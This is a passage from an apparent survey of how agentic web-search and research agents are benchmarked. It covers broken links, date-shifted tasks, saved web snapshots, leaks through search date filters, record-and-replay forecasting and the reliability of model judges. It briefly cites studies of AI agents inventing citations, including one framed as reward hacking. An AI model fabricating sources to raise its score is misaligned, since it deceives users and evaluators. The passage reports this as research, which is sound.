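| Law and compliance | 432 | 26% |
| Government statistics | 61 | 25% |
| Science and health | 47 | 19% |

Kamiński and colleagues attribute the high figure for developer tools to content that has version numbers and rarely changes after publication. The 90 percent figure is based on only 29 calls. Law and compliance supplied nearly half of all calls, so the overall figure of 33 percent depends on the mix of domains. The researchers left out another 320 calls that failed for unknown reasons. If all of these were permanent failures, the share of broken calls would be at most 26 percent.

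A result can change without changing the answer. For example, a search for scientific articles may return one new title but still include the article that the agent cited. This may be why the EverydayBench scores fell by only about a tenth in a month, while two-thirds of the repeated calls in DynamicMCPBench gave new results. The two studies also measure different things, possibly over different intervals.

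Differences between fields are a bigger problem for a benchmark than the average. A judge scoring later would be lenient on an answer about software versions and hard on one about recent medical research. Kamiński and colleagues avoid this by scoring agents against recorded results, and other benchmarks avoid it by using saved copies of the web.

### When the judge cannot open a page

A judge that fails to open a cited page has to record something, and benchmarks follow different rules.

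EverydayBench records the claim as "unverified", and the model judge decides how much that matters for the component. Mind2Web 2 counts the claim as unsupported, so a blocked booking page that nobody had saved by hand would lower the Lisbon answer's score from 1 to 0.67.

*LongSearchEval* (2026) separates access problems from faulty citations. Its evaluator reuses saved text where it can and retries pages that failed to load earlier. It records an access problem only if every page cited for a claim fails because of a timeout, network fault, block or temporary outage. Invented addresses, irrelevant pages, and pages that load but do not support the claim do not count as access problems.

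Each rule for unreachable pages gives agents a different incentive. If these pages count as failures, an agent scores higher by avoiding sites that block software, even if those sites have the best hotel offers. If they count as neutral, an invented link that never opens is penalized less than a real link to the wrong page. Scoring pages differently depending on why they are unreachable helps only if the evaluator can tell the reasons apart.

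Web archives can help distinguish pages that have disappeared from pages that never existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) looks up every dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive has a copy from any date, the address is "stale", meaning that the page once existed. If it has none, the study counts the address as hallucinated. This works for well-known pages but will sometimes count a real page as hallucinated, because the archive does not hold every page. For example, it is unlikely to have a booking page for one hotel on two particular nights.

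*Verified Misguidance* (2026) describes a citation to a government website that no longer existed. The site would have been an ideal source, but the researchers marked the citation as impossible to evaluate. The model had produced the address from its training data, so a live search might have revealed that the site was gone.

An "unverifiable" label can also mean that the judge could not open a page or that the evidence did not settle the claim. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), the judge gave this label to 2.74 percent of 6,852 citations. In 23.9 percent of those cases, its explanation mentioned that a site had refused access. The true share of access problems is probably higher, because the judge may not have mentioned every refusal. If a benchmark reports the number of unreachable pages for each system, readers can at least see how much its rule for such pages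 could have affected the ranking.

### Dates in the wording of a task

A task can go out of date before an agent runs it. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) examines WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 websites. More than 75 of the tasks contain fixed dates, such as a request for a hotel in Bali from January 1 to 4, 2024. No agent can book a room for a past date, so later researchers moved the dates forward, often without explaining how.

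The choice of new dates affects how hard the tasks are. Many booking sites have calendars in which the agent must click from month to month, so booking a stay ten months away takes more steps than booking one three weeks away. One of the studies that Akkil and colleagues reviewed added eight months to each date. *Back to Basics* (2026) moved the dates in 64 hotel and flight tasks forward by exactly three years. This keeps the season and the length of stay but changes the weekday. A Friday in December 2023 becomes a Tuesday in December 2026, so a weekend trip becomes a midweek one with different prices. The researchers warn that their scores are not comparable with those on the full set, partly because they also removed tasks.

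Akkil and colleagues replace fixed dates with placeholders, which a program fills in with real dates before each run. The Bali task now asks for a hotel for a stay starting 20 days after the current date and ending 24 days after it, so the agent always sees ordinary dates about three weeks ahead. The researchers also changed a request for locksmiths "open now" to one for locksmiths open at 10 a.m., because "now" depends on the hour and time zone of the run.

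Date placeholders don't remove every difference between runs. A date three weeks ahead may fall in a quiet week in November or in the Christmas holidays, when few hotels have rooms. Teams that want to compare two systems closely still need to run them on the same days.

When a task uses a relative date such as "next weekend", the agent has to work out the actual dates. Mind2Web 2 now words several of its tasks this way. This wording is closer to how people ask, but it also tests whether the agent knows today's date.

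Two other approaches avoid moving dates. *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a set of administrative tasks in healthcare, states in every prompt that today is Wednesday, February 25, 2026, so deadlines and appointments mean the same thing in every run. A fixed date suits a closed environment, but on the live web it would have the agent looking for rooms on nights long past. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) favours tasks that do not depend on time. Its researchers promise to check 23 web addresses and 20 tasks by hand regularly, and to archive every old version of the benchmark so that earlier scores keep their meaning.

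Some task sets are valid only for a limited time. *Fara-7B* (2025) introduces WebTailBench, whose designers expected its tasks to remain valid until at least the end of November 2025. A score from a later run means little unless someone has updated the tasks.

### Why "most up-to-date" is not a usable criterion

Suppose a rubric for the Lisbon hotel report requires "the most up-to-date information" on visitor numbers. A judge without web access has only the figures from its training data, and may reject a newer figure as an error. A judge with web access may find a figure published a week after the agent finished and mark the report as outdated. In both cases, the judge would penalize a good report while applying the criterion as written.

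The criterion also doesn't specify which source to use. A statistics office may publish a quick estimate in February and a corrected figure in May, while a hotel association publishes its own count every month. The association's number is newer but the office's corrected figure is more reliable, so experts could reasonably disagree about which one the report should use.

A judge can apply a criterion about a changing fact once the criterion names a date and a source, as in "The report gives the latest annual visitor figure that the national statistics office had published by the date of the request." LiveResearchBench's placeholder for the evaluation date supplies the date but not the source. For a hotel price, the criterion might be that the amount matches a copy of the booking page saved within an hour of the answer.

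### Changes that the request does not mention

Even a precise criterion about dates covers only the facts its designers thought of. For example, when a user asked for a five-day itinerary in Normandy, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended an afternoon at the Bayeux Tapestry Museum, which is closed until October 2027. When the user asked about the museum directly, the same model found the closure and suggested alternatives.

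*BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) builds a benchmark around this difference, using 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from public office that took place between February and June 2026. The events come from Wikidata, a public database. For each event, a model wrote direct and indirect questions. A direct question might ask whether Tony Hoare, the British computer scientist who died in March 2026, is alive. The indirect question asks for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword for a new book, without mentioning Hoare.

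Because many names are acceptable, Phukan and colleagues only check that the answer does not recommend the person who is no longer available. An agent that would never have named that person could pass by chance, so they first ask each model the indirect question three times without search and keep the question only if the model recommends the person every time. All the events happened after the models' training data ends, so a model has to search to learn of them.

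The table gives the accuracy of the models with their own search tools at high reasoning effort.

| Model | Deaths, direct | Deaths, indirect | Offices, direct | Offices, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 92.0% | 98.5% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 87.5% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100.0% | 72.5% | 99.0% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 69.0% | 96.0% | 85.7% |
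| GLM-5.1 | 98.5% | 64.5% | 91.0% | 74.5% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 86.0% | 34.5% | 89.6% | 72.2% |

The median gap between direct and indirect questions about deaths was 40.5 points at low effort and 27.5 at high effort. The gap for offices was smaller at both levels. Phukan and colleagues suspect that models check who holds an office more readily because officeholders change routinely.

To find out why models failed, the researchers gave them all the same search tool and recorded every query. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort level, at least 75 percent of the failures on questions about deaths came from runs in which the model made no search that could have revealed the death. Claude Opus 4.7 ran no search at all on 23 percent of these questions, even at high effort. It was right 78 percent of the time when it searched at least twice, so its main weakness was not searching. The models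 in this study already have successors, so the gaps may be narrower now.

An answer passes the test if it leaves out Tony Hoare, even if it recommends somebody else who has died. Deaths and changes of office are also easier to look up than many events that could spoil a plan. Phukan and colleagues give the example of a drought that drives the animals away from a safari reserve. The reserve is still open, so an agent that checks the opening times will find nothing wrong.

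*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) tests a related skill by changing only the date of the question. It gives the agent the same records each time but resumes the conversation after a scheduled event has passed, then checks whether the agent's advice changes accordingly.

Facts about deaths are useful in a benchmark because a delay in judging doesn't affect the score. An answer that recommends a dead author for a foreword will still be wrong next year. The museum in Bayeux is harder to handle, because an itinerary that includes it while it is closed will become a good answer when it reopens. The judge needs to know when the user is travelling, which the request for a five-day itinerary does not mention.

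## Testing on a saved copy of the web

A judge that opens cited pages weeks after an answer was written can mark a correct answer wrong because the pages have changed. A web snapshot avoids this problem. It is a saved copy of web pages that every tested system searches instead of the live web. If a benchmark team saves several thousand pages about Lisbon hotels in June, a system tested that month and another tested in December will search the same hotel listings and prices, and the judge will read the same pages. Apart from chance variation between runs, any difference in score comes from the systems.

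A snapshot also holds the search engine constant. Commercial search services change their indexes and rankings without notice, so a developer who tests a new model a month after the old one can't tell whether the model or the search improved. For this reason, *BrowseComp-Plus* pairs BrowseComp's questions with a fixed collection of documents. *CORE* (2026), a paper on search agents, reports that the collection has 100,195 documents for 830 questions.

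With a constant search engine, researchers can also see where a model loses information. *ScholarGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) let models search 570,000 academic papers with a program that always returns the same list for the same query. Gemini 3 Pro's searches turned up 95.8 percent of the relevant papers, and the model kept nearly all of them. The much smaller Qwen3-8B, with extended thinking, found 58.0 percent of the relevant papers and kept 45.8 percent. Most of the papers it missed never turned up in its searches, and it rejected the rest. On the live web, the search engine might have caused some of these losses.

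### DeepResearchGym

Searching a collection built around the test questions is easier than searching the web. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) offers researchers a free search service over two much larger collections. One is the English part of ClueWeb22-B, about 87 million of the most visited web pages as they stood in 2022. The other, from the FineWeb dataset, has more than 180 million English documents that an automated crawl gathered in December 2024.

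A system uses the service through two commands, "search" and "fetch". The search command takes a query and returns a ranked list of pages. The service stores each page as 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning, converts the query the same way, and looks for the pages with the closest numbers. To save time, it checks only promising candidates, which finds 90 to 95 percent of the ten pages that a full comparison would rank highest. The fetch command returns the saved text of a page. A judge can use it to read exactly what the system read, so a late evaluation avoids the kind of decline that EverydayBench's scores showed after 30 days.

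Ning and colleagues scored reports on 1,000 questions drawn from real Bing queries for which people had opened many pages. A model extracts key points from the pages people clicked, and a judge, GPT-4.1 mini, determines what share of those points the report covers. The judge also rates clarity and insight. It measures how many claims have a link and how well the linked pages support them, with half credit for partial support.

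The researchers ran five systems twice, once with each system's usual commercial search service and once with the saved pages from ClueWeb22.

| System | Key points covered, live | Key points covered, saved | Insight, live | Insight, saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | 60.6 | 64.7 | 81.5 | 78.0 |
| Hugging Face DeepSearch | 33.0 | 35.2 | 48.0 | 52.4 |
| OpenDeepSearch | 32.9 | 42.8 | 47.0 | 49.5 |
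| Search-o1 | 28.9 | 29.9 | 36.8 | 37.9 |
| Search-R1 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 11.9 | 11.2 |

Ning and colleagues conclude that the systems generally keep their relative ranking when they search saved pages instead of the live web. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because almost any method would put GPT-Researcher first and Search-R1 last (the last two systems in the table write short answers, not reports). The two systems that scored level when using live search were 7.6 points apart on saved pages. Four of the five systems covered more key points with the saved pages, possibly because the key points come from pages in the same collection.

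Scores on the saved copy and the live web matched less well for individual questions than for averages. The match was moderate to high for the stronger systems' key-point scores and lowest for citation scores, because different search results change both the evidence a system finds and the claims it makes. Ning and colleagues see this as a reason to give every system the same search service. The lower match for citations also makes a system's citation score on a saved copy a poor guide to how well it will cite sources for the same question on the live web.

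Saved pages can also inflate a system's score. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested one model on six benchmarks with stored search results and again with a live search service. The live scores were the same on one benchmark and 1.4 to 8.2 points lower on the other five. The paper attributes the drop on search-heavy benchmarks to the stored documents being more relevant than live search results. It calls the results consistent because the benchmarks that were easy with stored results were also easy with live search. But the test covered only one model, so it can't show whether two systems would rank in the same order with stored results as with live search.

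DeepResearchGym has no saved-page scores for the study's two commercial products, from OpenAI and Perplexity. Outsiders normally cannot replace the search engine inside a closed product, so a snapshot mostly tests open systems, or models that researchers connect to a search tool themselves.

### Why a date filter does not recreate the past

Some researchers restrict live search by date, for example with Google's "before:" filter, to try to get the benefits of a snapshot without saving pages. This is common in tests of forecasting, where a model must use only evidence from before the question opened to predict an event whose outcome is already known.

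El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested whether search engines' date filters keep out later information. They took 393 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, wrote 10 to 20 search queries for each, and set the filter to the day the question opened. They collected about 100 pages per question from Google, and a similar set from DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. A model judge rated how much each page revealed about later events.

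| Worst leak found for a question | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| At least some later information on the topic | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| At least a weak hint about the outcome | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| At least a major clue | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| The answer itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

These figures include every question for which at least one of roughly 100 pages leaked later information, so an agent that read only ten of those pages would encounter a leak less often. About a third of all pages contained later information. The share was about 46 percent or more for questions from 2021 and 2022 and about 27 percent for those from 2025, because older pages have had more time to change.

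Later information gets through the filters in four ways. The simplest is an update to an old page. For a question from November 2021 about North Korean missile launches, the filter returned a database first published in 2017 that now listed launches up to 2023. New material can also appear around an unchanged article. For the same question, the filter returned a 2016 article with a list of related stories, one of which reported a launch in December 2023.

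A page's own date can be wrong too. One page listed its last update as 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, so checking that date would not have excluded it either. A page can also reveal the answer by what it leaves out. For a question about whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024, the filter returned a CNN timeline of the conflict up to 2025. The timeline included no war, so a model could infer that there had been none.

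El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on forecasts with the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability of an event and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

| Pages given to the forecasting model | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score |
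|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Only pages with a major clue or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |

The clean pages barely helped the model, so nearly all the apparent benefit of searching came from the leaks. The effect is probably close to a worst case, because Google had returned at least one page with the answer for each of the 93 questions in this test. The model also received the leaking pages on their own, whereas a real search would mix them with dozens of harmless ones.

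A hotel benchmark would have the same problem. If an evaluator filtered for pages from before last June, the results could include a booking page that first appeared in 2019 but now shows today's price.

Filtering pages by their content works better but still lets some leaks through. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for forecasting tests, removes search results that mention events after the cutoff, but 137 of a sample of 10,000 remaining results (1.37 percent) still stated a later fact. If the leaks were spread evenly, an agent that read 50 results would have about an even chance of seeing one. The filter also removes some permissible material, such as articles about events already scheduled by the cutoff.

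A dated snapshot service returns the stored text of a page instead of its current text. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) uses one for 26 long engineering tasks. Agents search the web as it was on October 1, 2026, before the tasks were published, so they cannot find leaked solutions. The paper also reports a test on 150 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. With the snapshot, a model's forecasts were as good as the market's prices at the time. With only a publication-date filter, its forecasts beat the market by 0.052 in Brier score.

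Even this snapshot doesn't fully recreate the past, because the search engine still ranks pages by today's standards. Cole and colleagues found that it slightly favoured papers and software that later became prominent, so an agent could pick a future success just by choosing the first result.

### Recording searches while the answer is unknown

Recording what a search engine returns on the day preserves both the pages and their ranking. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, did this for 150 questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, starting on September 14, 2026. Their procedure is known as record-and-replay:

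1. Every two days, a model writes up to four queries for each open question, such as one for the latest news and one for evidence against the likely outcome.
2. A program sends the queries to four commercial search services and stores each result with its source, query and time. If a service's results leave a gap, the model can send it up to two more queries.
3. Once the outcome is known, the tested models read the stored results in their original order and make a forecast at each step, without access to any live service.

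The program hides results that show the market's own price, which a model could otherwise copy. It also hides anything dated later than the step, because some pages show the date of an upcoming event.

To find out whether recording was necessary, Tao and colleagues repeated some of the queries for 60 questions after the outcomes were known, with each service's date filter switched on. Gemini 3.8 Flash then made forecasts from the recorded results and from the repeated searches.

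| Search results | Questions where results all but stated the outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded before the outcome | 10% | 0.224 |
| Serper, repeated with date filter | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, repeated with date filter | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, repeated with date filter | 92% | 0.080 |

The 10 percent in the first row mostly reflects facts that were already public and false alarms by the judge. Exa's filter let through the 61 percent of its results that had no date. Anyone who relied on the filter would have concluded that the model was better than the prediction markets, which scored 0.176 on the full set of questions.

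Recording also lets researchers change one part of a system at a time. Four models given the same Tavily results differed by at most 0.027 in Brier score. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score varied by up to 0.043 across search services, mostly because Serper's results were worse. A gap of this size between two complete products in a live comparison could come entirely from their search engines.

### Pages that nobody stored

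A recording contains only the results of searches somebody ran, a small part of what a system could have found. In ForecastGym, about four in five of the web addresses collected for a question at one time came from only one of the four services. At each later collection, more than 40 percent of the addresses were new. Over its lifetime, a question gathered 374 different addresses on average, about three times as many as in a single collection.

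Tao and colleagues had a model examine 111 cases in which the forecasts were much worse than the market price. It attributed nearly three times as much of the shortfall to public information that the forecasting model never received as to information that the forecasting model misread. Often, another search service had returned the missing fact, or the query-writing model had never looked for it. An agent that would have searched for it gets no credit, because every agent in a replay reads the same saved results. ForecastGym therefore tests how well a model reasons from evidence but not how well it searches. Researchers have to collect new results live to test a new way of searching.

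Benchmarks that let an agent write its own queries need a rule for queries whose results weren't saved. For example, the saved copy may include results for "hotels in Lisbon" but not for "Lisbon hotels".

| What happens to an unrecorded query | Example | Risk in a hotel task |
|---|---|---|
| The program returns the results of the most similar stored query, or an error if none is close enough | *MTA-Agent* (2026), in training | The agent asks about Saturday and gets Friday's prices |
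| A model reads the eight most similar stored queries and invents a plausible result | *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a travel-planning test | The agent recommends a room that never existed |
| The program searches the live web | *WeAgent-MMSearch* (2026), in training | Systems tested on different days see different prices |
| A search engine looks through a large saved collection | DeepResearchGym | The collection has no page for the hotel |

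GroupTravelBench keeps its invented results out of the main store and logs the queries so that researchers can run them on the real services later. Until then, one agent may receive real evidence and another invented evidence, even if their plans are equally sensible. A store built from one system's searches also favours similar systems, because their queries are more likely to match. Publishing the share of unrecorded queries for each system would show how much this matters.

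A large searchable collection avoids that bias and gives agents more freedom, but its pages are only as recent as its last crawl. ForecastGym's recordings are more recent but cover far less.

### How a saved copy ages

A saved copy differs more from the current web every day, though for some subjects this matters less than one would expect. *Still Fresh?* (Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues, 2026) compared copies of the code and documentation of ten software projects from October 2024 and October 2025. The main project was LangChain, a toolkit for building applications with language models. Over that year, its repository shrank by 67 percent, from 11,037 documents to 3,628.

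The researchers used 203 LangChain questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and 640 key facts that a model had extracted from the questions and answers. All but one of these facts still had support in the newer copy. Much of the relevant material now came from other projects, such as LlamaIndex, a competitor that had expanded its documentation. LangChain's own repository supplied 51 percent of the supporting documents in 2024 and 25 percent in 2025.

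Kuissi and colleagues also ran 14 search methods on both copies. How much the methods' ranking changed between copies depended on the measure. A Kendall's tau of 1 means the methods rank in the same order on both copies.

| Measure | Kendall's tau | Pairs of methods that swapped places (of 91) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents in the top 50 | 0.978 | about 1 |
| Ranking of relevant and varied documents in the top 10 | 0.846 | about 7 |
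| Share of key facts covered by the top 20 | 0.692 | about 14 |

These results are reassuring for anyone replacing an old copy with a new one, but only if they also redo the relevance labels. Kuissi and colleagues had a model label the documents in each copy separately. If they had reused the 2024 labels, pages that became relevant in 2025 would have counted as wrong results.

The study covers one technical subject and uses questions whose answers stayed largely valid, so it doesn't show that the 2024 copy would be good enough for questions that developers ask in 2025. Ning and colleagues say that a weakness of DeepResearchGym is its limited coverage of recent and time-sensitive content.

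Old pages, like old questions, are also more likely to be in a newer model's training data. ForecastGym evaluates a model only on questions that opened after the model's release.

### Testing agents on old website designs

Websites change their layout as well as their content. A booking site might move its calendar or hide the price behind a button, and an agent that worked last month may then fail. On the live web, researchers can't study this systematically because they don't control when a site changes or what else changes with it.

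Ishmam and Marino (2026) built three websites for *TIMEWARP*: an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop with about 1.18 million real products. Each has six versions, most of them modelled on designs from different periods of the web, from early pages with the search box at the bottom to modern ones with pop-up advertisements. The articles, products and 231 task goals are the same in every version, so a change in score between versions comes from the design.

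Results depended heavily on how the agent read the page. The open model Qwen3-VL 8B completed 20.4 to 27.8 percent of the tasks, depending on the version, when it worked from the page's code, and 2.6 to 21.4 percent when it worked from screenshots with numbered labels on the buttons and links. Human testers completed 97 percent in every version.

Training on a single design made agents less adaptable. Ishmam and Marino trained the small model Qwen3 4B only on the oldest version. Its success rate fell steadily as the designs became more modern, from 23.0 percent on that version to 9.7 percent on the fifth. When trained on five versions instead, the model succeeded 29.7 percent of the time on the sixth, which was not in its training data, and 30 to 32 percent of the time on the others. The study tested only fairly small open models, so larger commercial agents may cope better with redesigns.

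### Choosing between live and saved tests

Live tests measure what users get, including the product's own search engine, pages that block automated visitors and current prices. But nobody can repeat a live test exactly, so *LongSearchEval* includes excerpts of the pages its evaluator saw.

Saved copies allow exact comparisons, and researchers can rerun an old system next to a new one years later. They can help test whether a new model reads sources more carefully than its predecessor, but not whether an agent finds a room that is available tonight. Most saved pages also don't respond to clicks, so an agent cannot enter its dates into a booking calendar and see the price. Working replicas of websites partly solve this. For example, an agent can place an order in TimeWarp's shop and receive a confirmation code, but the shop's products and prices never change.

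Many teams could use both a saved copy of the web and live search. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) trains agents on DeepResearchGym's saved pages, then tests them with live search to see whether what they learned carries over. A team developing a hotel-finding agent could compare new versions on a saved copy, then test the best ones with live search on the same day, using the same requests.

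## How far the scores can be trusted

A saved copy of the web gives every system the same pages and every judge the same evidence. But a judge can still misread an answer, and the benchmark can have too few tasks to tell two systems apart.

### How often a judge misreads one criterion

Most ways of scoring a long answer rely on judging whether it meets a given criterion. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, built a test set called RuVerBench to measure how often models judge this correctly. Each of its 2,458 cases pairs a finished output and one criterion with a human label of "satisfied" or "not satisfied". The outputs are research reports in 1,615 cases and coding agents' logs in the other 843. The reports average 7,100 tokens, and the logs are much longer.

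The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of satisfied criteria that the judge accepts and the share of unsatisfied criteria that it rejects. In 984 of the 1,615 research cases, the report does not satisfy the criterion, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right 61 percent of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50 percent. Peng and colleagues calculate balanced accuracy for each of four types of criterion and average the results.

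| Type of criterion | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Kimi K2.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 95.6 | 94.6 | 93.6 | 95.1 | 91.7 |
| Numbers | 93.8 | 90.4 | 91.9 | 93.3 | 90.6 |
| Logic | 95.7 | 92.8 | 91.2 | 86.4 | 83.9 |
| Facts | 93.8 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 91.0 | 86.3 |
| Average of the four | 94.7 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 91.4 | 88.1 |

Facts and logic were harder for most judges to assess than format. A judge can quickly check whether a report has a table, but it has to follow an argument across several pages to decide whether the report explains a cause.

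The best judge scored 94.7, about the same as the human reference of 94.5. Two groups of people labelled every case separately, and the researchers settled the disagreements to produce the final labels. The human reference is the two groups' average score against those labels. This comparison favours the people, because any verdict the two groups agreed on became the final label, even if it was wrong.

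The test cases also use cleaner criteria than ordinary evaluations do, because Peng and colleagues removed any that were subjective, combined several independent conditions or needed outside information. The judge sees only the question, the report and the criterion, so the test does not measure how well the judge checks facts against sources.

When the researchers read the judges' explanations, they found two common mistakes. Some judges accepted partial matches, such as a table row that lacked the study title and statistical test the criterion required. Others added requirements of their own. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected a report that correctly described a software filter because the report did not call the filter a necessary measure.

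The mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1 percent on average, so using a panel of different models should correct more errors than asking one of them repeatedly.

### Prompts, batches and votes

Peng and colleagues also tested common ways of running a judge, using six models and a fifth of the cases.

One prompt told the judge to accept equivalent wording, and another told it to require explicit and complete satisfaction. The changes on research reports ranged from −4.0 to +2.4 points, with no clear pattern. On coding logs, the strict prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6 by 9.2, so a prompt tuned for one judge can harm another.

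Batching several criteria into one call saves money. With two to four criteria per call, accuracy on research reports changed by −6.5 to +2.3 points. On the longer coding logs, every model lost accuracy with four or five criteria per call, and Kimi K2.6 lost 31.3 points with four.

**Majority votes.** Here the evaluator asks the same judge several times and takes the most common verdict. If one call is right with probability *p*, a majority of *k* calls (for odd *k*) is right with probability

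*P* = the sum, from *j* = (*k* + 1)/2 to *k*, of C(*k*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*k* − *j*),

where C(*k*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* calls out of *k*. For *p* = 0.8, five votes raise the chance of a correct verdict to 94 percent. For *p* = 0.3, they lower it to 16 percent. Voting removes hesitation but reinforces a consistent misreading. On research reports the gain never exceeded 1.2 points, and most of it came from the first three to five votes.

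The form of the verdict also affects how closely a judge matches people. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang and colleagues compared three judges with human-reviewed labels on 3,695 verdicts, and all three matched the labels better with yes-or-no verdicts than with three levels. Some of that difference arises because two options leave less room for disagreement than three.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a correct answer must pass 34 checks to earn a perfect score, and the judge correctly passes it on each check with probability *a*. If the judge's errors are independent, the answer earns a perfect score with probability *a*^34.

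| Checks to pass | Judge 99% accurate | Judge 95% accurate | Judge 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (the three Lisbon hotels) | 91% | 63% | 39% |
| 24 | 79% | 29% | 8% |
| 34 | 71% | 17% | 3% |

The 99 percent column matches the figure from Mind2Web 2's audit of 720 checks, and the 95 percent column is close to the best result on RuVerBench.

Wrongly passed answers do little to offset these errors. To pass an answer that fails one of the 34 checks, the judge has to miss that failure and accept everything else, which happens less than 1 percent of the time at either 99 or 95 percent accuracy. Judge errors therefore lower measured success rates. A system that truly succeeds on half of such tasks would appear to succeed on 36 percent with the 99 percent judge and 9 percent with the 95 percent judge. A true ten-point lead over another system would shrink to seven points with the better judge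 and to less than two with the worse one.

Averages are much more reliable. If a report meets 80 percent of its criteria and the judge is right 95 percent of the time on both satisfied and unsatisfied criteria, the report's expected score is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. A report that meets 60 percent would get 0.59, so the judge's errors shrink the gap between them from 20 points to 18. With 25 criteria per report, random judge errors shift a single report's score by about 4 points, but the average over 100 reports by only about 0.4.

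The judge's errors are often not independent. For example, a booking site's confusing layout may lead the judge to misread the prices of all three hotels. When errors cluster in a few answers, more answers have no errors at all. At 99 percent accuracy, the share of correct answers with a perfect score can be anywhere from 66 percent, if no two errors fall on the same answer, to 99 percent, if all errors fall on the same few answers.

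A judge can also misread the same criterion every time. If it always gets one of the 34 checks wrong, it is still 97 percent accurate, but no correct answer to that task ever earns a perfect score, and repeating the judgment does not fix this. When checks depend on each other in a sequential tree, one wrong verdict near the start removes the credit for everything after it. Chen and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a plain weighted sum ignores these dependencies and credits later criteria whose precondition failed.

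When one call covers all 34 checks, a single misunderstanding can spoil several verdicts, which concentrates the errors in fewer answers. But if batching also lowers per-check accuracy from 99 to 98 percent, the share of perfect scores, assuming independent errors, falls from 71 to 50 percent. An evaluator can find out which effect is larger only by comparing whole-answer scores with and without batching.

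### Sampling error and the number of tasks

Even with a perfect judge, a system's score is uncertain because it comes from a limited sample of tasks. For a success rate *p* measured on *n* independent tasks, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A success rate of 28 percent on 120 tasks has a standard error of √(0.28 × 0.72/120) = 0.041, or about 4 percentage points, so the usual 95 percent interval runs from 20 to 36 percent. Halving the standard error would take 480 tasks. On EverydayBench's 77 tasks, the standard error of the top pass rate is 5.7 points, which is more than the gap between first and third place.

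Adding criteria to each request does not make up for having few requests. ResearchRubrics has 2,593 criteria for 101 requests. If the criteria were independent, a score of 68 percent would have a standard error of 0.9 points. But all the criteria for a request apply to the same report, which may be good or bad throughout. If the standard deviation of scores across requests is 20 points, the standard error is 20/√101 = 2.0 points, however many criteria each request has. Adding three hundred criteria to a request about the Lisbon hotel market would measure that one report more precisely, but it would not show how well the system handles a question on tax law.

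### Repeated runs and resampling

Agentic search systems give different answers to the same request, so evaluators often run each task several times. Extra runs help less than extra tasks because outcomes on the same task are similar. *Contain, Conform, Compare* shows this for a small coding agent. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs on each of 128 tasks, in which the agent never solved 83 tasks, always solved 10, and had mixed results on the other 35.

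*ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents in simulated workspaces, measured a correlation of 0.48 between runs of the same task. With *k* runs per task and a correlation of *r*, the standard error becomes

√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* ).

If the same correlation applied to the example of 28 percent on 120 tasks, three runs of each task would lower the standard error from 4.1 to 3.3 points, and no number of repeats would bring it below 2.8. Counting the 360 runs as independent tasks would give 2.4, which is too low.

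Repeats still help answer the narrower question of whether a new version beats the old one on these particular tasks. A developer asking this only has to allow for variation between runs, which is about 1 point for the coding agent with 512 runs in total. A customer who wants to know how the agent would do on similar new tasks also has to allow for the choice of tasks, and the same data then give a standard error of about 3 points.

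Resampling by task, also called a task-level bootstrap, handles repeated runs without a formula. *ClawsBench* describes these steps:

1. For each task, average the results of its repeated runs.
2. Draw tasks at random until the sample is as large as the benchmark. The same task may come up more than once.
3. Average the results of the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times. The middle 95 percent of the averages forms the interval.

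*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a data analysis benchmark, also draws whole tasks when a task has several scored items, because drawing the items individually would treat them as independent.

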